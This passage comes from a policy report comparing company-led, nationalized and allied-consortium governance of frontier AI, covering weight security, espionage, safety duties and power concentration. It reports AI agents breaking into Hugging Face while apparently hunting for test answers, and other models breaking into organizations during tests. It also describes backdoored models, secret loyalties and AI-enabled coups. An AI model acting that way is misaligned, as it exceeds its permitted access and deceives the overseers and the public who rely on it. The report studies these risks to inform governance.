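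Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company might reasonably protect its weights against state hackers but use only ordinary good security practice for its methods. Guarding the methods more closely than the weights would make less sense, because the weights reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to the attackers each should usually stop.

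| Level | Attackers | Typical protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, password rules, encrypted disks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; regular tests by friendly hackers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, a program to detect insiders, two independent layers of defense |
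| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their routine operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The limit on outgoing data slows theft because model files are so big. If the hardware let only one megabyte a second leave the building, copying a two-terabyte model would take 23 days, and someone might notice. Some experts RAND interviewed thought such limits were cheap and very useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would get in the way of legitimate work.

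They disagreed even more about the top levels. A few thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security agencies. Work on SL5 continues, and in May 2026 Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first revision of a standard for AI data centers.

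The companies don't publicly rate themselves on this scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the industry, puts them at roughly SL3. Anthropic's own account is close to that. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's document, Anthropic's protections are meant to stop criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not state attackers or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic adds that no leading AI developer can stop those last two groups yet.

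Anthropic plans to keep improving its security until at least July 2027, its target date for a broad set of upgrades. In May 2026 it was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much they would slow its researchers, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had done little work on physical security to match. The company thinks its systems could do the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so it may have the models most worth stealing before it finishes the upgrades.

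Other companies have planned for weaker security. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes older versions of their policies. It reports that Google DeepMind planned for SL4 at most, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research, and that OpenAI intended to write a standard later.

### Has China already penetrated the companies?

*America's Superintelligence Project* makes the boldest claim about theft: "All of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). The Harrises rely mainly on interviews with people they don't name. A former defense official with long counterintelligence experience gave them the same assessment. A former senior intelligence official described secret cases in which China had obtained unpublished Google research and passed it to university students. A former OpenAI researcher told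 them about two security flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable weights, and said managers had left the flaws open for months. For an earlier report, company insiders told the Harrises that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

Some of these people were well placed to know, but outsiders can't check what they said. The OpenAI flaws show only that a theft was possible.

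None of the following public cases shows that China took the weights of a leading American model. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with Chinese firms, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage. A Chinese hacking group sent malicious emails to OpenAI's employees. Chinese hackers also obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key and used it to read American officials' email. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned details of its technology, though the company reportedly believed he had no ties to a foreign government.

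Chinese companies have also copied models from the outside by training their own models on the answers, which doesn't require a spy. Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations* reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If anything, the accusation is weak evidence against the idea that China already has everything, since a company with Claude's weights would have little reason to go to so much trouble. But Chinese intelligence may not share what it steals with every Chinese company, and a competent theft may leave no trace.

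China probably has at least some sources in companies this valuable. The Harrises advise assuming that it knows every American algorithmic secret. That assumption is prudent when designing defenses, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it is true.

### One target or several

Forethought first considers why a merger might make theft harder. A single project would have fewer security systems to break into and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money than any one company, and probably the government's best security teams.

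A single project that replaced the private AI companies would be a more valuable target, so China might attack it earlier, before its defenses were ready, and with better teams. Some weaknesses also increase with the number of people and buildings, regardless of who employs or owns them. A project much larger than the companies it replaced could have more of these weaknesses than all of those companies combined.

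Suppose each of five companies has an independent 10 percent chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then 41 percent. A merged project would be less likely to suffer a theft even if heavier attacks raised its risk to 30 percent. But a thief who broke into it would get the country's best model and everybody's methods, rather than perhaps the third-best model from one company. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, so merging could either increase or reduce the expected harm from theft.

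Forethought points out that better defenses would shut out many criminals and smaller states, but that China has the skill to keep trying and would have a stronger motive. A merger is therefore more likely to limit the spread of dangerous models than to protect an American lead.

The comparison also depends on how much the US government would do to secure the companies if they stayed separate. IFP, a think tank, has proposed a national sprint to SL5. Some common requirement is probably necessary, because a company that slows its research to protect it will fall behind competitors that don't. Anthropic's policy includes recommendations that the company says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

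### Clearances, compartments and remote sites

A government project would use the methods that protect nuclear weapons. Staff would need clearances based on background checks. Compartments would let each cleared person see only the information their job requires. Isolated sites would make it harder to carry anything out or listen in from a neighboring building.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, stopping routine operations by leading state hackers would require staff to work in rooms shielded against radio signals, report their personal relationships, and take compulsory vacations so that a stand-in might notice something odd. To stop top-priority operations, some staff would also have to live on site, accept limits on travel, and never work remotely. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

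That last rule would especially hurt AI research, because researchers often have to combine findings from different areas. An engineer who could explain why a training run keeps failing may not have permission to look at it. Experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered the physical measures essential against foreign states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the cost.

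Clearances would exclude many of the people who build the models now. A senior researcher at one leading company told the Harrises that well over half of its researchers were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. The Harrises say that Chinese intelligence pressures people, including some American citizens, through their relatives and property in China. If so, a citizenship rule would miss some people at risk while excluding many who have done nothing wrong.

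*America's Superintelligence Project* suggests expanding Limited Access Authorizations, which national laboratories use to employ foreigners on some classified work. These authorizations don't currently cover top-secret information, and RAND's SL5 calls for protection equivalent to top secret, so the government would have to change the rules or keep foreign researchers away from the most important work.

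Excluding foreign scientists can help a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at Caltech, lost his US security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The United States let him leave for China in 1955, and he later led China's missile program.

Classification would also shut out most outside critics. Cleared auditors could inspect the project, but a university researcher who found a flaw couldn't publish it, and fewer people would see it if officials misused the models. Companies also withhold information. Anthropic didn't publish its caveats about six of the ten security controls it listed in August, presumably to avoid helping thieves, and the Harrises' sources complained in 2025 that the government didn't know what the companies were building.

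### What Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled the Nazis and settled in Britain. Peierls recruited him for the British bomb project in 1941, and he was soon passing secrets to the Soviet Union. He came to the United States with the British scientists in late 1943 and moved the next year to Los Alamos, where he worked on the plutonium bomb.

General Groves protected the Manhattan Project with clearances, guards, mail censorship and strict compartmentalization. But Oppenheimer wanted the scientists at Los Alamos to discuss each other's work, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs was authorized to take part. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb. The Soviet Union exploded a close copy in August 1949, although the CIA had considered 1953 the most likely date. Fuchs confessed in January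 1950.

Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building its first atomic bomb. It couldn't save much more, because the Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors. But a government that stole model weights and already had enough chips could run the model almost at once.

A ban on foreigners would have kept Klaus Fuchs out of Los Alamos, but it would also have excluded Rudolf Peierls and the rest of the British team. It wouldn't have stopped Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist who independently gave the Soviets information about the same bomb. The project's secrecy was much more effective at keeping Americans uninformed than at keeping the Soviets uninformed. Truman received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945, years after Soviet intelligence had learned of the project.

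### Adding allies to the list

Fuchs got into the Manhattan Project partly because Groves accepted Britain's assurance that its scientists were trustworthy. An allied consortium would have to accept similar assurances from every member, since each government vets its own citizens.

Existing agreements reduce this risk. The Five Eyes countries have shared intelligence since the 1940s, and the United States has agreements on protecting classified information with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands. Such agreements generally require a government to protect what it receives about as well as the sender would and to get the sender's consent before passing it on. People with access can still leak secrets. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer, sold Five Eyes intelligence to Russia for several years until his arrest in 2012.

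Security depends on how many people can access the weights, as well as on their nationality. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure if more than a few dozen people can access them. If each of the nine founding countries in MacAskill's proposal wanted access for just five people, that would make 45, before counting the contractor's engineers. Splitting the key to the weights among members would help protect a stored copy, but not one in use.

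AI companies have lost control of models by sharing them with outsiders. RAND counted at least one leading model, and perhaps two, that had permanently leaked by 2024. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023, shortly after Meta began giving it to selected researchers. Mistral also had a model leak, which it blamed on an employee of an early customer.

A consortium could share different secrets with different people. Governments voting on whether to deploy a model need to know what it can do and how it failed in testing, but they don't need its weights or the methods used to build it. This would limit how many people had access to the weights and methods, but if Washington shut the allies out, their engineers would not know enough to build the next model themselves.

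### Restricted models without nationalization

In 2026 the companies became more secretive about their best models while remaining private. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group of organizations in April, hoping to prevent attacks on banks, power grids and hospitals. Anthropic also restricted the successor, Mythos 5, and gave the public only the safeguarded Fable 5. In August it began offering Mythos 5 to more defenders through its security products, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026).

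Anthropic also had a stronger model, Model 2, that it didn't plan to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions for internal use (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). OpenAI, too, restricted GPT-5.6 at first.

A company can restrict access to a model without concealing what it can do. Anthropic, for example, published evidence of Mythos's cyber abilities when it limited access to the model. But outside researchers can't check such evidence without using the model, so the public has to rely more on the company's word and on the few testers it gives access to.

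Limiting access to a model doesn't always keep unauthorized people out. In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw to get a digital key that worked on Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and says they never reached the weights. The company also expects stealing weights to become more tempting as it closes other routes to its models. A company that withholds a model because it is dangerous will therefore have to guard that model better than the ones it sells to everyone.

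## Who is responsible for safety under each design

Protecting a model from theft does not stop the model itself from causing harm. The best-known AI accident of 2026 involved an unreleased model that OpenAI was still testing, so someone has to be responsible for safety long before a model reaches customers.

Responsibility for safety consists of five duties: setting the standard, testing, stopping a training run or release, reporting accidents, and paying for harm. The table compares the company-led design as it worked in late 2026 with Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a centralized government project and MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI." "Blank" marks a duty, or part of one, that nobody clearly holds.

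| Duty | Company-led | Nationalized | Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Each company, under state disclosure laws. Blank: a federal standard | Project leaders, with a civilian board judging each safety case | Member governments |
| Testing | The company and evaluators it invites | The project's evaluators, checked by auditors | Probably the contractor. Blank: an independent tester |
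| Stopping | The company. Officials can use laws meant for other purposes | Technical staff briefly, then senior officials, the board or the president | Founders with shutdown keys. Blank: how many must agree |
| Reporting accidents | The company, to some states. Blank: a general federal duty | Staff, to the project's leaders. Blank: telling the public | Blank: who must tell the members, and how soon |
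| Paying for harm | The company, if a victim wins in court | Probably taxpayers. Blank: who could claim | Blank: how members would divide the bill |

### The summer accidents and the pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents were apparently looking for answers to the test, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests.

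The companies investigated these accidents and decided what to change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also examined the Hugging Face break-in. Altman said in September that OpenAI now prepares a safety case before any large round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expects to make a model much more capable. In remarks reported in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said older company policies focused on finished models.

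OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's six-week delay show that companies will sometimes give up time for safety. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had gone public two weeks before he announced the delay, and its shares rose more than 10 percent on the day of the announcement, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The shares had fallen the week before, so the rise doesn't prove that investors like delays, but the announcement clearly didn't cause a panic.

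Each company still chose when to stop and when to resume. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Those employees can object or resign, but they can't make the company stop.

### Voluntary rules from Washington

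Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wanted President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI innovation and security to go further and require tests for cyber and biological risks, loss of control, and the automation of AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That month, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, and Anthropic offered its own plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic's plan would add regular risk reports and independent evaluators to what California and New York already require. It would let federal law override state law only on the specific safety functions that the federal law covers.

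Congress passed neither plan. Instead, the heads of the leading companies signed their voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. Trump called it "morally binding," but it has no legal force. A company that broke the accord would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, which may matter more to a Pentagon supplier than to a company with no government business.

On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Clayton is a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission with no background in technology. His group has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to review AI's risks and the existing laws, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He opposes a pause and thinks consumer-protection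 and product-liability law can deal with AI's harms.

Clayton's group includes officials with different interests in the companies. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and Andrew Ferguson, the antitrust official who distrusted the companies' request for a waiver. Clayton oversees intelligence agencies that want the most capable models. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites a report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. An official who depends on a model for such work has a reason not to look hard for grounds to stop the model.

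### What Amodei and Altman want

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies, where they would get "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops." He also asked the industry to slow down together, and the heads of Google DeepMind and xAI supported the general direction.

On September 18, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to control what they publish, have no other significant business with the companies they examine, and never accept payment that depends on their findings. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. In 2025, Accenture had formed a business group with Anthropic to bring Claude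 to Accenture's clients, which looks like the kind of relationship the signatories wanted to rule out.

In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei asked Congress to put much of this into law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally, and submit to outside testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The government could block training or deployment above certain capability thresholds if safeguards were inadequate, even without proof of immediate danger, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek az emberi kontroll* (2026).

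He also proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without people intervening or understanding the work. If a company now produced such a model every four months, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to seven months. The real delay would be shorter, because engineers could keep working with the older model. Enforcing the wait would require an inspector to see how the company uses its models internally, so this part of the plan depends heavily on the embedded evaluators.

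Altman and Brockman published their essay on limiting superintelligence a few hours later. Only Amodei clearly asked for a binding law, although headlines presented the two essays as a joint plea for regulation. OpenAI wants shared standards, but its essay doesn't make any government responsible for enforcing them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay also doesn't say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

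Both plans need a reliable way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity, the company's preferred measure, is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, the security executive Pankit Desai said that officials can't enforce a capability threshold until they can measure capability. They could start with simpler triggers, such as the compute used in training, but these would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

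Some of Amodei's critics want stricter rules. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that regulators could stop an unwilling company from gaming them. He adds that the companies promised evaluators full employee-level access but are giving them less, partly to protect trade secrets. If so, Congress would have to define access in detail, or the companies would decide what inspectors may see.

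Anthropic also announced on November 30 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group. Later that week, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and five other companies backed a government call to move quickly to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The companies cooperated in this case, but no general federal rule specifies whom a developer must warn about such a discovery, or how soon.

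### Would binding rules favor large companies?

David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb," but that businesses with many small custom models could not. Accenture's contract averages $200 million a year. A company worth around $1 trillion can easily pay that, but the expense would bankrupt most startups.

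Congress could avoid much of this problem by covering only companies that train the largest models. Companies that can spend billions of dollars on a training run can afford inspections. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed exempting models below a significant capability threshold from licenses and audits. But a high threshold would also exempt smaller models that many safety advocates consider dangerous because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

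In a September post that appears in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for a law. He argued that they already have a strong motive because they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging cyberattack. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that liability is fairer to small companies, since its cost grows with what a product does, and criticizes Amodei's first essay for never mentioning it. Amodei says in his second essay that he wants to keep existing liability law and that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

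Amodei and Sacks both accept holding AI companies liable for harm, but Amodei thinks it isn't enough. He is probably right about the largest risks. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $5 trillion of damage, so its owners have no financial reason to prevent the other $4 trillion. A victim also has to show which model caused the harm, which may be impossible after a cyberattack. And a court usually orders payment only after the harm has happened. Sacks has a better case on ordinary commercial harms, where a customer can identify the company and the company can pay.

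Members of both parties were working on stronger government powers over AI before the November elections. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that senators were negotiating a power to block the release of unsafe models, and that companies could challenge a block in federal court. A separate House bill would let the secretary of homeland security order AI products slowed, suspended or shut down. Sacks fears that a future administration would use its power to approve models to censor their output. A law could reduce that danger by letting the government block models only for specific physical and cyber risks.

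Without a dedicated regulator, officials would keep improvising. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI ended within weeks through informal negotiations. They want Congress to create an expert agency with authority over safety testing, competition and data protection. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a body more like FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could be quicker to set up because the industry would supply the money and expertise, but its inspectors would then depend on the companies they inspect.

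### The Atomic Energy Commission's double role

A nationalized project would avoid that dependence, but the government would be inspecting its own work. It has done this before. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's factories and laboratories in 1947 and made the country's nuclear weapons. In 1954 Congress also told it to promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety, so if it refused a license, it slowed the industry it was supposed to build.

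A reactor near Detroit showed how this could go wrong. In 1956 the commission's own safety advisers said they did not have enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe at that site. The commission approved construction anyway and at first kept the advisers' report from the public. Labor unions sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. Under an independent regulator, the same accident might still have happened, but the public would probably have learned of the advisers' doubts sooner.

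By the early 1970s, some of the Atomic Energy Commission's own researchers were publicly questioning whether emergency cooling systems would work. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian safety, and a research agency that later became part of the Energy Department took over weapons and development.

Advocates of an AI project often cite this division as a model, but it left oversight of weapons production largely to the people who ran it. In 1989, the FBI raided Rocky Flats, an Energy Department plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs, over environmental crimes. The contractor pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine. Congress had created an outside board in 1988 to examine the department's nuclear weapons sites, but the board can only make recommendations. A secret AI project would resemble Rocky Flats more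 than a civilian power station, so the civilian board in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would need powers that Congress has never given an outside regulator over nuclear weapons production.

Clayton has described his task as having two parts. He told CNBC about the early days of flying, "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time." The Federal Aviation Administration had both jobs for decades, until Congress removed its duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a crash in Florida killed 110 people and critics blamed the agency for being too close to the airlines.

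### Can a government ignore commercial pressure?

Supporters of a nationalized project reasonably reply that even an honest company has to earn money, and may lose customers, staff and investors if it pauses development for a year. A government can keep paying its staff to do safety research during a pause. It can also order every other American developer to pause, if Congress has given it the authority.

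The Navy's nuclear reactors are the best evidence for this view. One organization has designed them and regulated their safety since the 1950s, and the Navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the program for more than three decades, had great technical authority and stayed long enough to live with the results of his decisions. A single government body can therefore build a dangerous technology and keep it safe, at least when it has strong leadership and understands how the machines fail. AI researchers don't yet understand their models as well as the Navy's engineers understand reactors.

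Governments can face pressure to take safety risks even when they aren't seeking profit. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters advised against launching Challenger in cold weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, the company's managers reversed it, and seven astronauts died. NASA had promised a busy launch schedule and had already postponed this flight several times.

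A race with China could put much more pressure on an AI project. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said, according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026). A government that believes this may find stopping as hard as any company would, and it would have more power to silence its critics.

A nationalized project might not have to compensate the people it harms. In 1947 a ship carrying fertilizer from government-owned plants exploded at Texas City, killing nearly 600 people. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that the victims could not sue, because federal law protects the government from claims over many policy decisions. Congress voted to compensate them two years later. An act creating an AI project could waive that protection in advance, so that victims could sue without waiting for Congress to act.

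### Votes on releases and repairs

An allied consortium would make it harder for one government to act recklessly. MacAskill's main proposal requires a majority of both votes and founders to deploy a new model. If tests showed that a model deceived its overseers, and Washington wanted to release it anyway because China had something similar, any four founders could block the release. They would face less pressure than American officials to show quick results, though they might fear offending Washington.

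The same rule could delay an urgent repair. Engineers often fix a model by training it further, and the result may count as a new model that needs a new vote. Suppose each founder independently has a 70 percent chance of approving a repair within a day. If only the United States had to approve, the chance of approval within a day would be 70 percent. If six of the nine founders must agree, and one of them has to be the United States because of its voting share, the chance falls to 56 percent. Until the repair was approved, members would have to keep using the faulty model or switch it off.

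The project could reduce this problem by making it easier to stop a model than to release one. Two or three founders might be able to suspend a model immediately, while restarting it would need the full double majority. Engineers could also have standing permission to restore the last version that the members approved, though that would not help if the older version had the same flaw. Suspending a model can be dangerous if a hospital depends on it, so the founders would need to agree in advance on which services to keep running.

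Aviation offers some evidence that several independent authorities can act faster than one. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the plane the next day and European regulators did so a day later. The American regulator, which had certified the plane and relied on Boeing's own staff for much of that work, waited another day. But each regulator could protect people in its own territory by banning the plane from its airspace, whereas a country that banned a dangerous AI model could still suffer a cyberattack by someone using it elsewhere.

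The members would also have to decide who pays for the damage from such an attack. Under the 1972 treaty on damage from space objects, countries that launch an object together are jointly liable, so a victim can claim the full amount from any of them. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada asked for about C$6 million and received C$3 million. If an AI treaty copied the joint liability rule, New Zealand could have to pay for damage from a release that it had voted against.

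## Who ends up holding power under each design

A model that passes every safety test may still be dangerous if the people who control it want to use it against their rivals or fellow citizens. Davidson and Hadshar lean against merging the AI companies mainly because of this danger.

### How a merger would concentrate power

Forethought expects a merged project to have far more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and no American rival with similar systems. If OpenAI used its best model to manipulate an election today, Anthropic and Google would have comparable models to help detect it and engineers who could recognize it. After a merger, most of those engineers would work for the project whose misuse they would have to expose.

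The public would also have less access to advanced AI. Companies with competitors have to sell their best models or lose customers, but a monopoly can keep its best model to itself and sell an older one. Newspapers, courts and opposition parties would then have much weaker tools than the project.

The project would probably also be closer to the president, who can't work with five companies as closely as with one. It would gain access to the government's money, soldiers and legal powers, and the project and the government would become less able to check each other.

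Forethought doesn't estimate how large these effects would be. They would matter less if one company was going to pull far ahead of the others anyway.

### Seizing power with fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, examines the extreme case. It argues that people who want to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. Davidson discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

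South Korea shows how much that cooperation matters. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag lawmakers out. They didn't, and within hours 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law. Drones and AI agents trained to obey the president might have carried out the order.

Davidson and his coauthors also worry about secret loyalties, where a developer trains a model to behave normally until it has a chance to help one person take power. This would be less likely to alarm people than an openly obedient AI army. Researchers have already hidden simpler behavior in models. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. A model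 with a secret loyalty could pass it on to its successors if it helped train them.

A small group could also gain an advantage from exclusive access to the best models for hacking, persuasion or military planning. A forum post, *the coup that arrived early*, argues that Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving Mythos Preview to selected organizations, poses this danger. The program does concentrate access, but dozens of organizations share it, and a public release would have carried its own risks.

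Power could also shift without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a country where elections continue and voters are happy because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why voters might lose influence. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to serve them. This could happen under any of the three designs.

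*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post by nonplus (2026) in Forethought's newsletter, estimates about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and routes led by a company make up about 8 percentage points. The numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model based on more gut estimates, so the ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the percentages.

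### What can stop a company

A board can dismiss a chief executive and still lose control of the company. OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days under a mostly new board. The employees decided the outcome because OpenAI would have been worth little without them. If AI models did most of the research, a chief executive could ignore the staff, whichever side they took.

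OpenAI's directors have since gained more specific powers. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in 2025, the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation can halt the release of a model. One member, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, argued in lectures in November that developers should probably slow down now, though he was speaking only for himself (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The power to halt a release might do little about a model that executives used only inside the company, where a plot would probably start.

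Shareholders are a weak check. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60 percent of the votes. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the board, but the company said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Shareholders also profit when their company dominates its market, so many would have little reason to object.

Rivals do more to limit a company's power, as long as they are close behind. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other, but warns that an intelligence explosion could give the leader unprecedented power. If one company automated its research three months before the others and then worked ten times faster, it would make two and a half years of progress, at the old pace, in those three months.

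The strongest check on a company is its own government, which can monitor it, fine it and, if necessary, send armed officers. This is the main reason nonplus gives the company-led routes a fairly low probability, and Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) likewise ranks a private company as the least likely kind of AGI project to end up governing the world. But this check fails if the president and the company work together, and nonplus counts that partnership as one of the two largest risks, along with an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI.

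### What voters could check

Supporters of public ownership can fairly say that private control already leaves enormous decisions to a few unelected executives. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, ask why the pace of AI should depend on companies that gain from moving first, and point out that voters can remove a government. September's White House accord did little to change who makes these decisions. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish violations.

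Public ownership would give Congress more direct authority over the project. Congress could set its purpose, question its managers, cut its budget and remove a president who abused it. Schneier and Sanders hope that such oversight would make the models open and responsive to the public. But they have civilian laboratories in mind, and voters would find it much harder to oversee a secret project under the president's command.

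After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush allowed the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without warrants. His administration briefed only a few members of Congress, and the New York Times didn't reveal the program until December 2005, more than a year after voters had reelected him. Officials inside the government had more effect on the program than Congress or voters did. In March 2004, leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI prepared to resign over parts of it they considered unlawful, and Bush agreed to change it. If AI systems did the legal and intelligence work, fewer people could resign in protest.

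Courts also have trouble with secret programs. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a later surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had intercepted their communications or was certain to do so. Truman announced on national radio that he was taking the steel mills, so the companies knew about it and could sue, and they won within two months. If a secret AI project spied on someone, that person might never find out.

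Impeachment is slow and has never removed a president, because conviction requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The threat of prosecution has also been weaker since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that former presidents have at least presumptive immunity for their official acts. Aschenbrenner's trust in the constitutional system is probably justified in ordinary circumstances. But that system depends partly on officers and officials who can refuse illegal orders, and a government AI project could replace many of them with AI.

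### Would allies restrain each other?

Amodei worries about a single government controlling AI as much as he worries about a single company doing so. In a September CBS interview, he suggested "some kind of joint governance" by elected governments and said it would take years to arrange. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes the interview and argues that a democratic process would start by asking people whether they want this technology at all. That objection applies to all three designs, since each assumes that someone should build AGI.

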